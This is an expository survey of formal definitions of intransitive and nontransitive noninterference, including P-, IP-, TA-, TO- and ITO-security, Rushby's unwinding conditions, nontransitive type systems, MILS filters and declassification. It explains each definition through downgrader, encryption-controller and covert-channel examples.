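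The assumption is more demanding for a state machine than for a CSP process. A CSP process can refuse "publish t" unless the plan contains t, so D never publishes something that H did not write. In the state machines of the earlier sections, any domain can perform any of its actions at any time. If the machine ignores "publish t" whenever the plan contains something else, L can find out whether H wrote t, and P-security fails. To be P-secure, the machine has to publish t whatever the plan contains, which means D is writing the text instead of releasing H's.

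### Whether the intermediary can decline to look

Comparing this test with the other definitions requires translating state machines into CSP, and van der Meyden shows that the result depends on the translation. In his first translation, each observation becomes an event that leaves the state unchanged and that a domain may perform or skip. The translated system passes Roscoe and Goldsmith's test exactly when the original machine is P-secure.

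The proof uses the fact that the machine is deterministic, so the test for L only needs to compare pairs of histories. If two histories are the same once H's events are removed, they must allow the same next events for L. Observing never changes the state, so all the observations can also be removed from both histories. This leaves each history's original purge for L.

What D has seen therefore makes no difference to L's view. For every history in which D looked at a secret before releasing it, there is another in which D performed the same actions without looking, and L's view must be the same after both. Van der Meyden suspects that Roscoe and Goldsmith meant to let L's view depend on D's observations.

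They did mention a variant for signals, which are events that a user sees but cannot block, though they gave no formal definition. Van der Meyden supplies one and applies it to machines in which each action returns an output to the domain that performed it. In this second translation the output must follow the action before anything else can happen, so D cannot skip it. The variant then coincides with ITO-security, under which L may also depend on what D observes as a result of its own action. (The variant doesn't work with the first translation. The observations that one can repeat without changing the state become, once hidden, an endless series of internal steps, and the system never settles.)

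The guarded channel satisfies this variant if "pass" shows D the message while delivering it to L, because the message is then part of the visible history. If D forwards the message without seeing it, D's output is the same whatever H sent, and the channel fails the test. So the variant rules out blind forwarding without requiring a separate action for every message.

The definition is lenient in another way, however. If "block" displays the message to D and then delivers it to L anyway, the machine still passes because, as van der Meyden points out, the definition permits L to know anything D has observed. In a model where D can observe without acting, H could even send information straight to L, as long as D saw it at the same moment. He concludes that such a definition might suit a policy under which D must be able to audit what passes from H to L, but not one under which D must control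 it.

Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) had already encountered this difficulty with ordinary secrecy policies in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*. In a state machine, an agent cannot avoid making an observation, whereas process algebras such as CSP commonly treat all of an agent's events as under its control. Some definitions of security match across the two models under either version of the translation, and others match under only one.

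Zhang offered the channel-like behaviour of the 1982 definition as a partial defence against Roscoe and Goldsmith's criticism of purge-based channel control. But these results show that Roscoe and Goldsmith's own test is the 1982 definition if observations are optional. In that case, their objection applies to ipurge rather than to purging in general, and their test is open to Rushby's complaint about the 1982 definition, that it rejects an encryption device whose output depends on what it received.

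### When passing through B is not enough

Rushby rejected the 1982 reading because it forbids A from affecting C even through B, but that is the right policy for some purposes. Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Nontransitive Security Types for Coarse-grained Information Flow Control*, introduced nontransitive noninterference for software built from components that only partly trust one another. Alice may trust Bob with her data without trusting everyone whom Bob trusts. Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2021), in *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, give the example of a social network where people share personal data with their friends but not with friends of friends.

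The definition applies to a program that runs once from start to finish. The domains are modules, and each variable belongs to one of them. If two initial memories agree on the variables of u and every other domain with an arrow to u, and the program finishes from both, then u's variables must have the same final values. This is very close to P-security, with initial values in place of actions. The definition does not cover what one could learn from the program's failure to finish.

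Dorothy Denning argued in 1976 that a policy like this is inconsistent. In the passage that Ahmadpanah and colleagues quote, she reasons that a value may move from A to B and then from B to C, so forbidding A → C contradicts those two permissions. This holds only if a value loses its earlier classification when it reaches B. If the system records where each value came from, B may pass some values to C and not others, and the contradiction disappears.

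Lu and Zhang's running example has three modules with the policy Alice → Bob → Charlie. Reduced to its assignments, the program does three things in order:

1. Bob.data1 := Alice.data
2. Charlie.data := Bob.data2
3. Charlie.data := Bob.data1

Each assignment follows an arrow of the policy, but Charlie ends up with Alice's initial value, so the program is insecure. Without the third assignment, it is secure. Bob's two variables are then like the isolated halves, B1 and B2, that Rushby would have split the intermediary into.

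Rushby thought it more natural for the policy to name the two halves separately. Zhang (2026), in *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security*, gives a practical reason not to. People who assemble software from others' components often don't know how those components work internally, and a service module may have many variables and functions that many applications share. Labelling each of them by hand is difficult and error-prone. A user can still say which modules should be isolated from each other and have a program work out which variables that affects.

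Zhang's example has a protected Library, a privileged Service and some Downloaded_Code from the internet. Arrows run both ways between Library and Service, and between Service and Downloaded_Code, but there are none between Library and Downloaded_Code. The downloaded code makes three calls to Service:

- It adds an entry to a log that an administrator reads by hand. This is allowed, because the data stays in Service.
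- It asks Service to print some data, which Service does with a function from Library. This is forbidden, because untrusted data now influences Library.
- It asks Service to look something up in Library. This is forbidden, because Library's data reaches the untrusted code.

The print call is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a caller gets a component with greater authority to use that authority on the caller's behalf.

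If the same arrows were read as an intermediary policy, they would permit all three calls, since Service handles the data every time. Under nontransitive noninterference, Service may use what it receives from either side but may not pass it to the other. In a 2020 talk, Ahmadpanah and colleagues described nontransitive policies as confinement and intransitive ones as declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. The choice depends on what one knows about B. Someone has presumably verified that an encryption device encrypts, but there may be no reason to believe that a service module built for many callers screens what they send.

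Checking labels one assignment at a time cannot enforce such a policy, because each of the three assignments in the running example looks harmless on its own. Lu and Zhang's type system, a set of rules for checking a program without running it, gives each variable a history of the domains whose information may have reached it. Every domain in the history must have an arrow to the variable's owner. Bob.data1 gets the history {A, B}, which the policy allows. Charlie.data then inherits A from Bob.data1, and the check fails because there is no arrow from Alice to Charlie. The rules also cover branches, so if a program sets Bob's variable to 1 or 0 depending on a secret of Alice's, they add A to that variable's history.

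### Two labels for each module

Ahmadpanah and colleagues proved that nontransitive noninterference reduces to the ordinary transitive kind. In a nontransitive policy, a module's label is used both to identify where information came from and to determine which information may end up in that module. The reduction uses a separate label for each purpose.

First, one rewrites the program so that each variable has three versions. The new program copies the initial values into temporary variables, runs the original program on those, and copies the results into a third set. The meaning of the program does not change, but its initial and final values are in different variables.

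The new labels are sets of domains. Information may flow from one label to another if the first set is contained in the second, and this relation is transitive. The initial values of a module u get the label {u}. Its final values get the set of all domains with an arrow to u, which always includes u. The temporary variables get the set of all domains, so that only an observer who may see everything can see them. For the running example this gives:

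| Module | Label of initial values | Label of final values |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {A} | {A} |
| Bob | {B} | {A, B} |
| Charlie | {C} | {B, C} |

Alice's data may end up in Bob because {A} is contained in {A, B}, and Bob's own data may end up in Charlie because {B} is contained in {B, C}. These two permissions no longer combine to let Alice's data end up in Charlie, because the first ends at {A, B} and the second starts at {B}. That flow is forbidden because {A} is not contained in {B, C}, but the third assignment causes it.

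An observer with the label {A, B} illustrates why the two notions agree. This observer sees the initial and final values of both Alice and Bob. Ordinary noninterference requires that if two runs start out the same for this observer, they also end the same. Applied to Bob's final values, this is exactly the nontransitive requirement. The argument works for any label, because an observer who may see a module's final values may also see the initial values of every domain with an arrow to that module.

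This doesn't contradict Rushby's result that clearances can express only transitive policies, because Rushby gives each domain one clearance and here each module has two labels. Using two labels still wouldn't work for an encryption device, because a pair of labels determines only whether information may get from one place to another, not by what route.

The reduction allows existing tools to check nontransitive policies. Ahmadpanah and colleagues built a prototype for JOANA, an analyser for Java programs, and tried it on four small examples. JOANA found both illegal flows in a version of the library example and accepted the program after the researchers removed the two calls. In another example, a client program reads a customer's balance from a bank and writes the customer's number to a log if the balance is positive. JOANA reported this flow too, because a log entry reveals that the balance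 was above zero even though the balance itself is never logged.

Existing tools can also be more precise than Lu and Zhang's type system, whose histories ignore the order of assignments. If Bob first sends Alice's data to Charlie and then overwrites it with his own, Charlie's final value contains none of Alice's data. The type system rejects this secure program, but an analysis that updates the labels as it goes through the program accepts it. Ahmadpanah and colleagues prove that their order-sensitive version accepts every program that the original type system does, and this example shows that it accepts more.

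However, the number of possible labels doubles with each additional module. Ahmadpanah and colleagues therefore describe a smaller set of labels, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of modules. Programs that read inputs and write outputs as they run don't need the copying, because relabeling the input and output commands is enough.

Zhang's 2026 paper suggests that the copies may not be needed for programs that run from start to finish either. The proof that Lu and Zhang's type system is sound, meaning that every program it accepts is secure, had existed only on paper. Zhang had it checked by machine for a small language of assignments, branches and loops, in 635 lines of the verification language Dafny. The proof groups a module's variables with all the variables that the type system has recorded as possibly influencing them. Nothing outside this group can affect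 anything inside it, so the standard two-level argument for secret and public data applies. This works only for programs that the type system has accepted, whereas the reduction with copies holds for every program.

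## Limiting each component to what it could have been told

Roscoe and Goldsmith objected to IP-security because it accepts downgraders that release too much. In *What, indeed, is intransitive noninterference?* (2007; journal version 2015), van der Meyden raised a different objection, that IP-security can let a domain learn something its intermediaries could not have told it even if they had released everything they knew.

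Suppose two secret domains, H1 and H2, release material to L through their own downgraders, D1 and D2. The policy's arrows are H1 → D1 → L and H2 → D2 → L. H1 and H2 could be intelligence agencies, D1 and D2 their declassification offices, and L a newspaper that receives the releases. The actions of the first four domains are h1, h2, d1 and d2. In a machine that Eggert and colleagues describe, L observes 0 until d1 has followed h1 and d2 has followed h2. L then observes 1 if h1 came before h2, and 2 if h2 came first.

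This machine is IP-secure. In the traces h1 h2 d1 d2 and h2 h1 d1 d2, ipurge_L keeps h1 because d1 follows it and h2 because d2 follows it. It preserves the order of the actions it keeps, so the two traces have different ipurges, and IP-security allows L to tell them apart.

Neither downgrader can tell the two traces apart. D1 has no arrow from H2 or D2, so in both traces it observes h1 and then performs its own release, d1. Likewise, D2 observes h2 and then performs d2. Combining their observations would not reveal whether h1 or h2 came first, because D1 and D2 have no shared clock. L has still learned the order of these two secret events from them.

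### What the two downgraders know together

Logicians call a fact distributed knowledge of a group if someone with all its members' information could deduce it. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), van der Meyden uses this concept to state the principle behind the example. If only the domains in some group may affect u, then whatever u knows about the outside world should be distributed knowledge of that group. The IP-secure machine violates this principle.

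Van der Meyden also considers the objection that L may see the order in which D1 and D2 act, which the usual definition of distributed knowledge leaves out. Under the policy L1 → H and L2 → H, a machine that shows H every action in order is P-secure, and H knows whether l1 came before l2. L1 and L2 cannot work this out even by combining what they have seen, so the principle would classify a secure machine as insecure.

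He repairs the principle by adding the order of the group's own actions to its pooled information. Together, L1 and L2 then know which of them acted first, so the harmless machine satisfies the principle. The two downgraders together also know that d1 came before d2. This is true in both traces, so it does not reveal whether h1 came before h2, and the objection to IP-security still holds.

### A record for each domain

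TA-security prevents the leak by computing the most that each domain could know after a trace. The letters stand for the transmission of information about actions. For a domain u and a trace α, ta_u(α) is a record built up one action at a time:

- ta_u(ε) = ε;
- ta_u(αa) = ta_u(α), if dom(a) has no arrow to u;
- ta_u(αa) = (ta_u(α), ta_dom(a)(α), a), if dom(a) → u.

The third rule treats every action as a message containing all the information the sender could have. When a domain with an arrow to u performs a, u's new record consists of u's old record, the acting domain's record just before the action, and the action itself. Since records contain other records, each one is a tree. Under the second rule, an action by a domain without an arrow to u leaves u's record unchanged.

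To compute the records for the two traces, let p be (ε, ε, h1), the record of a domain whose only information is that h1 happened, and let q be (ε, ε, h2).

| Trace so far | D1's record | D2's record | L's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | p | ε | ε |
| h1 h2 | p | q | ε |
| h2 | ε | q | ε |
| h2 h1 | p | q | ε |

After two actions, all three records are the same whichever secret action came first. The remaining actions, d1 and d2, are the same in both traces, so the records stay the same. With d1, L's record becomes (ε, p, d1), and with d2 it becomes ((ε, p, d1), q, d2). Written out in full, both traces give

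ta_L = ((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2).

A machine is TA-secure for a policy if, for every domain u and all traces α and β with ta_u(α) = ta_u(β), u observes the same thing in states s₀·α and s₀·β. The machine with two downgraders is not TA-secure, because L has the same record after both traces but observes 1 after one and 2 after the other.

L's record does contain the order of the releases. For h1 h2 d2 d1 it is ((ε, q, d2), p, d1), so L may learn which downgrader acted first. But L's record is the same for h1 d1 h2 d2 and h2 h1 d1 d2, even though h2 follows the first release in one and precedes it in the other. D2 cannot see d1, so it cannot report whether h2 came before or after it. A designer who wants L to know this can add an arrow D1 → D2. D2's record would then show d1 before h2 in the first trace and after h2 in the second, and D2 could pass the difference on to L.

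The definition mentions only what u observes at the end of a trace, but a real attacker would also remember earlier observations. Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, prove that the definition covers this attacker too. A machine is TA-secure exactly when any two traces with the same record for u also give u the same history of actions and observations. The equivalence holds because u's record includes all of u's own actions, along with u's record before each one.

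### The difference between TA-security and IP-security

Eggert and colleagues show that the only thing TA-security hides and IP-security does not is the order of certain actions. Two neighbouring actions a and b in a trace are swappable for an observer u if u is not one of the domains to which both actors have an arrow, and none of those domains performs a, b or any later action. Then no domain that could have seen both actions has had a chance to tell u which came first.

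In h1 h2 d1 d2, the actions h1 and h2 are swappable for L because H1 and H2 have no arrow to any common domain. If both secret domains had arrows to a single downgrader D, a later release by D would make h1 and h2 unswappable, and L could legitimately learn their order.

Two traces have the same record for u exactly when exchanging swappable neighbours can turn the ipurge of one into the ipurge of the other. A machine is therefore TA-secure if and only if it is IP-secure and no exchange of swappable neighbours changes what the observer sees. Two runs that differ only in the order of two swappable neighbours, but look different to the observer, are enough to demonstrate a violation.

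### Forwarding an unopened attachment

TA-security limits D to passing on what it could know, but D need not actually know it. In *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (2012), van der Meyden gives the example of a downgrader who receives an email attachment from H and forwards it to L without opening it. This is TA-secure because the policy allowed D to read the attachment. But if D is meant to review what leaves, it has failed to do so.

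TO-security rules this out by letting a domain transmit only what it has actually observed or done. The definition needs a record of D's experience, which van der Meyden calls its view. The view starts with the domain's observation in the initial state and grows as follows:

- when u performs an action, add the action and then u's new observation;
- when another domain performs an action, add u's new observation only if it differs from the last one.

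The second rule reflects the lack of a shared clock. A domain has the same view whether it observes 0 throughout two actions by others or throughout twenty.

The record for TO-security, to_u, is defined like ta_u, except that it starts with obs_u(s₀) instead of ε, and an action a by a domain with an arrow to u transmits view_dom(a)(α) instead of ta_dom(a)(α). As before, u must observe the same thing after any two traces with the same record.

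The honest downgrader machine for H → D → L satisfies this definition, because D sees h before releasing it. After the trace d, L's record is (0, 0, d), where the middle 0 is D's view. After the trace hd, it is (0, 01, d), because D's observation changed from 0 to 1 before D acted. The records differ, so the definition allows L's observations to differ.

Now suppose D's display is broken and always shows 0, but d still tells L whether h has happened. D's view before the release is 0 in either case, so both traces give L the record (0, 0, d). Since L observes 0 after one trace and 1 after the other, the machine is no longer TO-secure. It is still TA-secure, because ta_L does not depend on what D observes and contains h only in the second trace.

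Hiding information from D has therefore made the machine less secure in the sense of TO-security. Van der Meyden shows that P-, IP- and TA-security, by contrast, continue to hold if domains observe less. TO-security sets a minimum for what D observes as well as a maximum for what L observes. The minimum seems right when D is a reviewer but unnecessary when D is an encryption device, which can work without displaying the plaintext to anyone.

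An equivalent form of the definition shows what TO-security adds to P-security. L's observations may depend on the actions of the domains with an arrow to L, and also on what each of those domains had seen by the time it last acted. Rushby found this dependence missing from the 1982 definition. TO-security allows it, but only for information the intermediary has seen.

### Learning and releasing in the same step

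ITO-security (the I stands for "immediate") differs from TO-security on one kind of machine. Van der Meyden's example again uses H → D → L, with the actions h and d. At first D observes 0, even if h has happened. When D performs d, the machine checks whether h has happened and shows the result to D and L at the same time.

This machine is not TO-secure, because D learned the secret from the release itself. Before acting, D had observed only 0, so L's record is (0, 0, d) after both d and hd. Under ITO-security, an action can also transmit what its own domain observes as a result. The middle part of L's record then becomes 0d0 after d and 0d1 after hd, where 0d1 means that D observed 0, performed d and then observed 1. The records now differ, and the machine is ITO-secure.

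As an exception, when u itself performs a, u's record leaves out what u observes as a result. Otherwise, any observation would be justified by itself under the definition.

TO-security thus requires D to see the material before releasing it, while ITO-security is satisfied if D receives a copy on release.

### The order of strength

Van der Meyden proves that P-security implies TO-security, which implies ITO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies IP-security. None of these implications holds in reverse. Three versions of the H → D → L machine separate the first four definitions. In each version, L observes 1 once D has performed d after h. They differ only in what D observes.

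| Machine | Satisfies | Does not satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| D observes 1 as soon as h happens | TO-security | P-security |
| D observes 1 only when d releases the news to L | ITO-security | TO-security |
| D always observes 0 | TA-security | ITO-security |
| Two downgraders, with L observing which secret action came first | IP-security | TA-security |

The first machine, the honest downgrader, is not P-secure. In the third machine, D's view after the release is 0d0 whether or not h has happened, so even the fuller record used by ITO-security is the same for both traces.

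The implications hold for different reasons:

- Two traces with the same TO-record for L have the same purge for L, so P-security already requires L to observe the same thing after both.
- An ITO-record contains everything in the corresponding TO-record, so a machine that reveals no more than the TO-record also reveals no more than the ITO-record.
- In an ITO-secure machine, no domain ever sees more than its ta record contains, so equal ta records lead to equal observations.
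- Two traces with the same ipurge for u have the same ta record for u, so TA-security implies IP-security.

All five definitions are equivalent for transitive policies. Rushby had shown this for the strongest, P-security, and the weakest, IP-security, and the other three lie between them in strength. Every definition therefore agrees with the 1982 definition on clearance policies, so we can't use those policies to decide which definition is right for intransitive ones. Van der Meyden also proves that the definitions have the same order of strength in the model where domains observe only the outputs of their own actions.

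### Why Rushby's conditions prove more than he claimed

Rushby proved that his three unwinding conditions guarantee IP-security. Van der Meyden found that they also guarantee TA-security. Trying to apply the conditions to the machine with two downgraders shows why.

Suppose some relations ∼_u satisfied the conditions. Let s be the state after h1 h2 and t the state after h2 h1.

1. H2 has no arrow to D1, so by local respect h2 leaves D1's view unchanged. Weak step consistency then ensures that h1 has the same effect on D1's view whether or not h2 came first. So s and t look the same to D1 and, by the same argument, to D2.
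2. H1 and H2 have no arrow to L, so s and t also look the same to L.
3. D1 performs d1 in both states. The states looked the same to L and to D1, so by weak step consistency the resulting states look the same to L. They still look the same to D2, because D1 has no arrow to D2.
4. D2 performs d2, and for the same reason the final states look the same to L.

Output consistency requires L to observe the same thing in both final states. But L observes 1 in one state and 2 in the other, so no such relations exist.

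The general proof uses the same idea. The third rule for ta combines u's record, the record of dom(a) and the action itself, and weak step consistency limits views in the same way. Induction on the length of the traces then shows that two traces with the same record for u lead to states that look the same to u. By output consistency, u observes the same thing in both states.

### Why the proof method sometimes needs a larger machine

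The converse is almost true, but some TA-secure machines have no relations that satisfy the three conditions. For example, take H → D → L and add an operator X who can cut the line to L. X has an arrow to L but none to D. The machine has four states, and D observes 0 in all of them:

- the initial state, where L observes 0;
- the state after h, where L still observes 0;
- the state after h and then d, where L observes 1;
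- the state after X has cut the line, where L observes "off" forever.

X's action moves the machine from any other state to the last one. L learns only whether X has acted and, if not, whether D has acted after h. L's record contains both facts, so the machine is TA-secure.

But X has no arrow to D, so by local respect cutting the line must not change D's view. The initial state and the state after h must therefore both look to D like the state with the line cut, and so like each other. They also look the same to L, because H has no arrow to L. By weak step consistency, they must still look the same to L after D performs d, but L then observes 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

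Once the line is cut, the machine's state no longer records whether h happened. The proof still requires that information, although the machine's later behaviour doesn't depend on it. Van der Meyden solves this by applying the conditions to the unfolded machine, whose states are the traces themselves. It produces the same observations as the original, but each state records the full history.

On the unfolded machine, one can define α ∼_u β to mean that ta_u(α) = ta_u(β). With this relation, output consistency is the same condition as TA-security. Local respect follows from the second rule for ta, and weak step consistency follows from the third. A machine is therefore TA-secure exactly when its unfolding has relations that satisfy Rushby's conditions.

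This result explains why Rushby never found a matching completeness theorem for IP-security. Van der Meyden points out in the lecture slides *Applications to Security* that unwinding is complete only for a property stronger than IP-security, and then only on the unfolded machine. In practice, an engineer rarely needs the whole unfolding. In the example, adding one bit that retains h after the line is cut is enough. Eggert and colleagues later found different conditions that are complete on the machine's original states and also make automatic checking practical.

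Permissions have the same close connection to TA-security. Van der Meyden proves that any machine that satisfies his relaxed version of Rushby's access-control assumptions is TA-secure if its permission table fits the policy. Conversely, such a table can describe the unfolding of any TA-secure machine. For example, each domain can have an object that contains its ta record. A domain may read only its own object, but may write to the object of every domain to which it has an arrow. It can therefore add to a record that it cannot read, which Rushby's original second assumption would have forbidden.

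The permission table can also establish TO-security, but only if every domain always observes the contents of everything it may read. D then has no unopened attachments, because the system has already displayed them all.

### Pooled knowledge as a complete test

In the 2008 paper, van der Meyden goes beyond the example with two downgraders and shows that, for policies without cycles, one can define security entirely in terms of knowledge. Under such a policy, a machine is TA-secure exactly when everything a domain u knows about the other domains follows from the pooled information of the domains with an arrow to u.

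Each of these domains contributes to the pool its ta record from just before its latest action, because it cannot have told u anything it learned later. The pool also includes the order of the domains' actions and the points at which u acted. If each domain contributes its view instead of its ta record, the same condition is equivalent to TO-security.

The last item, the points at which u acted, is included because of a leak that needs only one downgrader. Suppose the policy is H → D → L, and L has its own action l. In this machine, once D has acted, L observes 2 if l was the first action of the run and 1 otherwise. L can then distinguish lhd from hld, so it knows whether h came before or after l. D could not have told L this, because the policy has no arrow from L to D and so D cannot see l. The machine is IP-secure, because ipurge_L keeps both h and l in their original order. It is not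 TA-secure, because both traces give L the same record, ((ε, ε, l), (ε, ε, h), d).

Van der Meyden's first version of the condition covered only facts about other domains. It did not detect this leak because whether h came before l is partly a fact about L. The final version also covers how the actions of other domains interleave with u's own.

This theorem covers only policies without cycles, which excludes many practical systems. If u can affect the domains that inform it, u may combine its knowledge of its own influence with the information they send, and deduce facts that those domains could not deduce even by pooling their information. A downgrading policy with the usual upward arrow L → H has such a cycle, so the theorem does not cover it, although TA-security still applies.

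### When the order of events matters

The order of two events can reveal a secret that neither event reveals alone. Suppose, in the example with the two agencies, h1 records a tip-off about a suspect and h2 records the start of surveillance. Each office may have good reason to release its own document. But a reader who also learns that the tip-off came first may conclude that it caused the surveillance, and that the first agency has an informant. Neither office could have taken this into account, because neither knew the order.

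Hostile code can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Suppose the policy is H → D → L, L checks for new documents at regular intervals, and the system stamps each released document with the number of checks L had made when H wrote it. If H can choose which of 1,024 intervals to write in, it can send ten bits with every document. D can remove text from the document, but this doesn't change the stamp, and D cannot determine what the stamp reveals. This system is IP-secure but not TA-secure.

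Whether ten bits per document matters depends on the secret. Mullins remarks, about a different leak, that a covert channel may be harmless if its bandwidth is low enough. Ten bits would reveal very little of a long report, but thirteen documents would be enough to send a 128-bit encryption key.

For some policies, including intransitive ones, IP-security gives the same protection as TA-security. If every two domains have an arrow between them in at least one direction, then for any two actions, one of the actors can see both. The result of Eggert and colleagues then implies that no two actions are swappable, so the two definitions agree.

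The common downgrading policy L → H → D → L is of this kind, so TA-security does not forbid the stamp there. The policy lets H see L's checks, so H could have told D how many there had been, and D could have told L. To stop the stamp, a designer would need either a local rule that requires D to remove it or TO-security, which forbids the stamp unless D sees it before the release.

The encryption controller falls between these cases. It has two intermediaries, Crypto and Bypass, but all the secret actions come from Red, and both intermediaries are allowed to see the order of Red's actions. The only additional ordering that IP-security lets Black learn is how Red's actions interleave with Black's own. That matters if Red contains hostile code and Black acts at a steady rate.

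A shared clock also narrows the gap. One can model it as a domain whose only action is a tick, with an arrow to every other domain. If a tick falls between h1 and h2, D1's record shows h1 before the tick and D2's record shows h2 after it. The two downgraders could then work out the order together, so TA-security lets L learn it. If h1 and h2 fall between the same two ticks, TA-security still requires their order to stay hidden from L. This happens much more often with a clock that ticks once a day than with one that ticks every millisecond.

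Anyone who proves security with Rushby's conditions also proves TA-security. The choice between the two definitions matters more to someone who tests traces directly or uses a tool built around ipurge, because a test based on ipurge would accept the stamped documents and the machine with two downgraders.

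## Does the policy limit what the intermediary passes on?

An arrow from D to L permits D to pass on everything it may know. Even TO-security, which limits D to passing on what it has observed or done, lets it pass on all of that. People who install a downgrader usually want a narrower rule, such as one that lets L see the plan but not the diary. They can leave the graph as it is and verify separately that D follows the narrower rule, or they can write the limit into the policy.

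### Verifying the intermediary by itself

The US Air Force's MILS initiative (Multiple Independent Levels of Security and Safety) keeps the graph simple and verifies D separately. Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, describe its two levels of design. At the policy level, designers draw the graph, decide which components to trust and write a local policy for each trusted component. At the resource-sharing level, they choose the mechanisms that keep components apart on shared hardware, such as a separation kernel, a very small operating system whose only function is to enforce the graph. The hope is that customers can buy verified kernels and verified trusted components off the shelf and combine their proofs.

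Someone still has to show that the combined proofs imply what the customer wants. The requirement that "the public never learns what our covert employees do" depends both on what D passes on and on there being no other route to the public. The graph alone can't guarantee it, because it allows information to reach the public through D.

### Labels on the arrows

Chong and van der Meyden connect the two proofs by labelling an arrow with a filter function. For an arrow from u to v, the function takes the trace so far and u's next action, and returns the information that action may pass to v. As in TA-security, each domain has a growing record that limits what it can observe, but an action over a labelled arrow adds to the receiving domain's record only the filter's output, which may be nothing.

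A filter may return only what u is permitted to know, so if two traces give u the same record, the filter must return the same output for both. If no arrow has a label, the definition reduces to TA-security. *Security policies for distributed systems* (2013) has a simpler version, in which each filter is a yes-or-no test on actions and a "no" hides the action from the observer.

The broken guard is IP-secure, but it fails under a filter that returns nothing for "block", because L's record is then the same whatever H sent. Roscoe and Goldsmith wanted to exclude such cases by making the definition of security stricter for everyone. With a label, the designer can make it stricter for a single arrow and choose how strict to be.

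Chong and van der Meyden's example of a real device is the Starlight Interactive Link, which connects one keyboard and mouse to a high-security network H and a low-security network L. A switch determines which network receives the input. Data from L may go to H and from there to the device S, but nothing secret may go to L. The arrow from S to L therefore has a filter that returns every use of the switch, written t, and every keystroke typed while L is selected. It returns nothing for other keystrokes.

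Suppose H performs an action h, and the user then types k₁, switches to the low network, types k₂, switches back and types k₃.

| Action | Network selected beforehand | Added to L's record |
|---|---|---|
| h | high | nothing |
| k₁ | high | nothing |
| t | high | t |
| k₂ | low | k₂ |
| t | low | t |
| k₃ | high | nothing |

Without the label, k₁ would enter L's record along with everything S could know, including h. Chong and van der Meyden prove that, with the label, L never knows any fact whose truth could be changed by adding or removing only hidden actions. This includes mixed facts such as "H acted between the first and second uses of the switch", although L may know about the switch.

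To verify a system against labelled arrows, an engineer can start with Rushby's check of the permission table, counting labelled arrows along with the others. For each labelled arrow, two further conditions apply to the objects that the sender may write and the receiver may read:

- if the filter returns nothing for an action, the action leaves these objects unchanged;
- if the filter returns the same output for two actions, and an object had the same value before each, it has the same value after each.

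In Chong and van der Meyden's model of Starlight, S adds each keystroke to a high log or a low log, depending on the switch setting. L can read only the low log. A keystroke typed while the high network is selected doesn't change the low log, as the filter requires. Only trusted components have labelled arrows, so if a reference monitor enforces the table, nobody has to inspect the software in H or L.

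However, checking only the intermediary is not always enough. Chong and van der Meyden also describe a government agency with a single data store for its covert employees and its other staff. A downgrader may tell the public about the other staff but never about the covert employees. The filter returns what the downgrader would have known if the covert employees had been cut off from everyone else, so the public provably learns nothing about what they do. But the store has already mixed the two kinds of data, and the downgrader may be unable to tell them apart. It would need reliable records of where each item came from. The high-security components would have to supply those records, so the designer would have to trust those components too.

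The copied diary raises the same difficulty, because a filter that permits "the text of the plan" also permits the diary once hostile code has copied it into the plan. Forbidding anything derived from the diary would stop the leak, but D cannot tell what was derived from it by reading the text.

### Marking releases in a program

In a program, the intermediary can be a single statement. Mantel and Sands (2004), in *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference*, adapted the intransitive idea to this setting. Their policy combines an ordinary ordering of clearances with a separate list of permitted exceptions, and only specially marked assignments may use the exceptions. Write [l := h] for a marked assignment that copies a secret h to a public variable l. Consider this program:

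if h = 0 then [l := h₁] else [l := h₂]

Mantel and Sands's condition rejects the program because the choice between its two marked assignments depends on whether h is 0, and no marked assignment has released that fact. The programmer can fix this by first releasing the result of the test with [l₀ := (h = 0)] and then branching on l₀.

The marks determine where a release may happen but not how much it may contain, since [l := h] publishes all of h. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the field's definitions by whether they restrict what a program releases, who controls the release, where it happens or when. They classify intransitive noninterference under "where" because it specifies a path through the security levels. Chong and van der Meyden consider their labelled graphs to cover "what", "where" and "when".

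A rule about "what" specifies which secrets must remain indistinguishable. If a program may reveal only whether a number is odd or even, it must produce the same output for 4 and 6, but may produce different outputs for 4 and 7. Such rules work badly for encryption. Suppose a rule permits releasing a message's ciphertext under a fixed key. Different messages have different ciphertexts, so the rule doesn't require any two messages to produce the same output, and a program that publishes the plaintext also satisfies it. Sabelfeld and Sands make this point about rules that name the expressions a program may release. The same problem affects filters on arrows, which restrict a component only when two filter outputs are the same.

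A definition can distinguish ciphertext from plaintext only if it limits the attacker's computing power. Sabelfeld and Sands place these definitions under "when", because the attacker can recover the secret only after an impractically long computation. The same category includes rules such as releasing a software key only after payment.

They also propose sanity checks for definitions. One is that marking more assignments as releases should never make a secure program insecure. Mantel and Sands's condition fails this check. It treats the execution of a marked assignment as visible, so "if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l" counts as revealing whether h is 42, even though l never changes. Removing the mark makes the program secure. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, gave a "where" condition that passes the check, along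 with separate conditions for "what".

### Who can steer the release

Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number, even though each release obeys the rule.

Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed, is meant to prevent this. It compares a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who can also change part of the system. It requires that if the passive attacker cannot distinguish two secrets, no active attacker can either. The copied diary clearly violates this requirement if the attacker controls some code in H and D always publishes the plan.

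| Attacker's code in H | Diary | What L reads |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 0 | the plan |
| does nothing | 1 | the plan |
| copies the diary over the plan | 0 | 0 |
| copies the diary over the plan | 1 | 1 |

All four runs are needed to show the violation. The last two show that L can learn the diary's contents through the attack, which violates robustness only if L couldn't learn them otherwise, and the first two show that it couldn't. By contrast, two traces are enough to show a violation of P-, IP- or TA-security, or of a policy with labelled arrows, since each requires certain pairs of traces to look the same to an observer. A tool that checks those properties by comparing two copies of a system would need four copies to check robustness.

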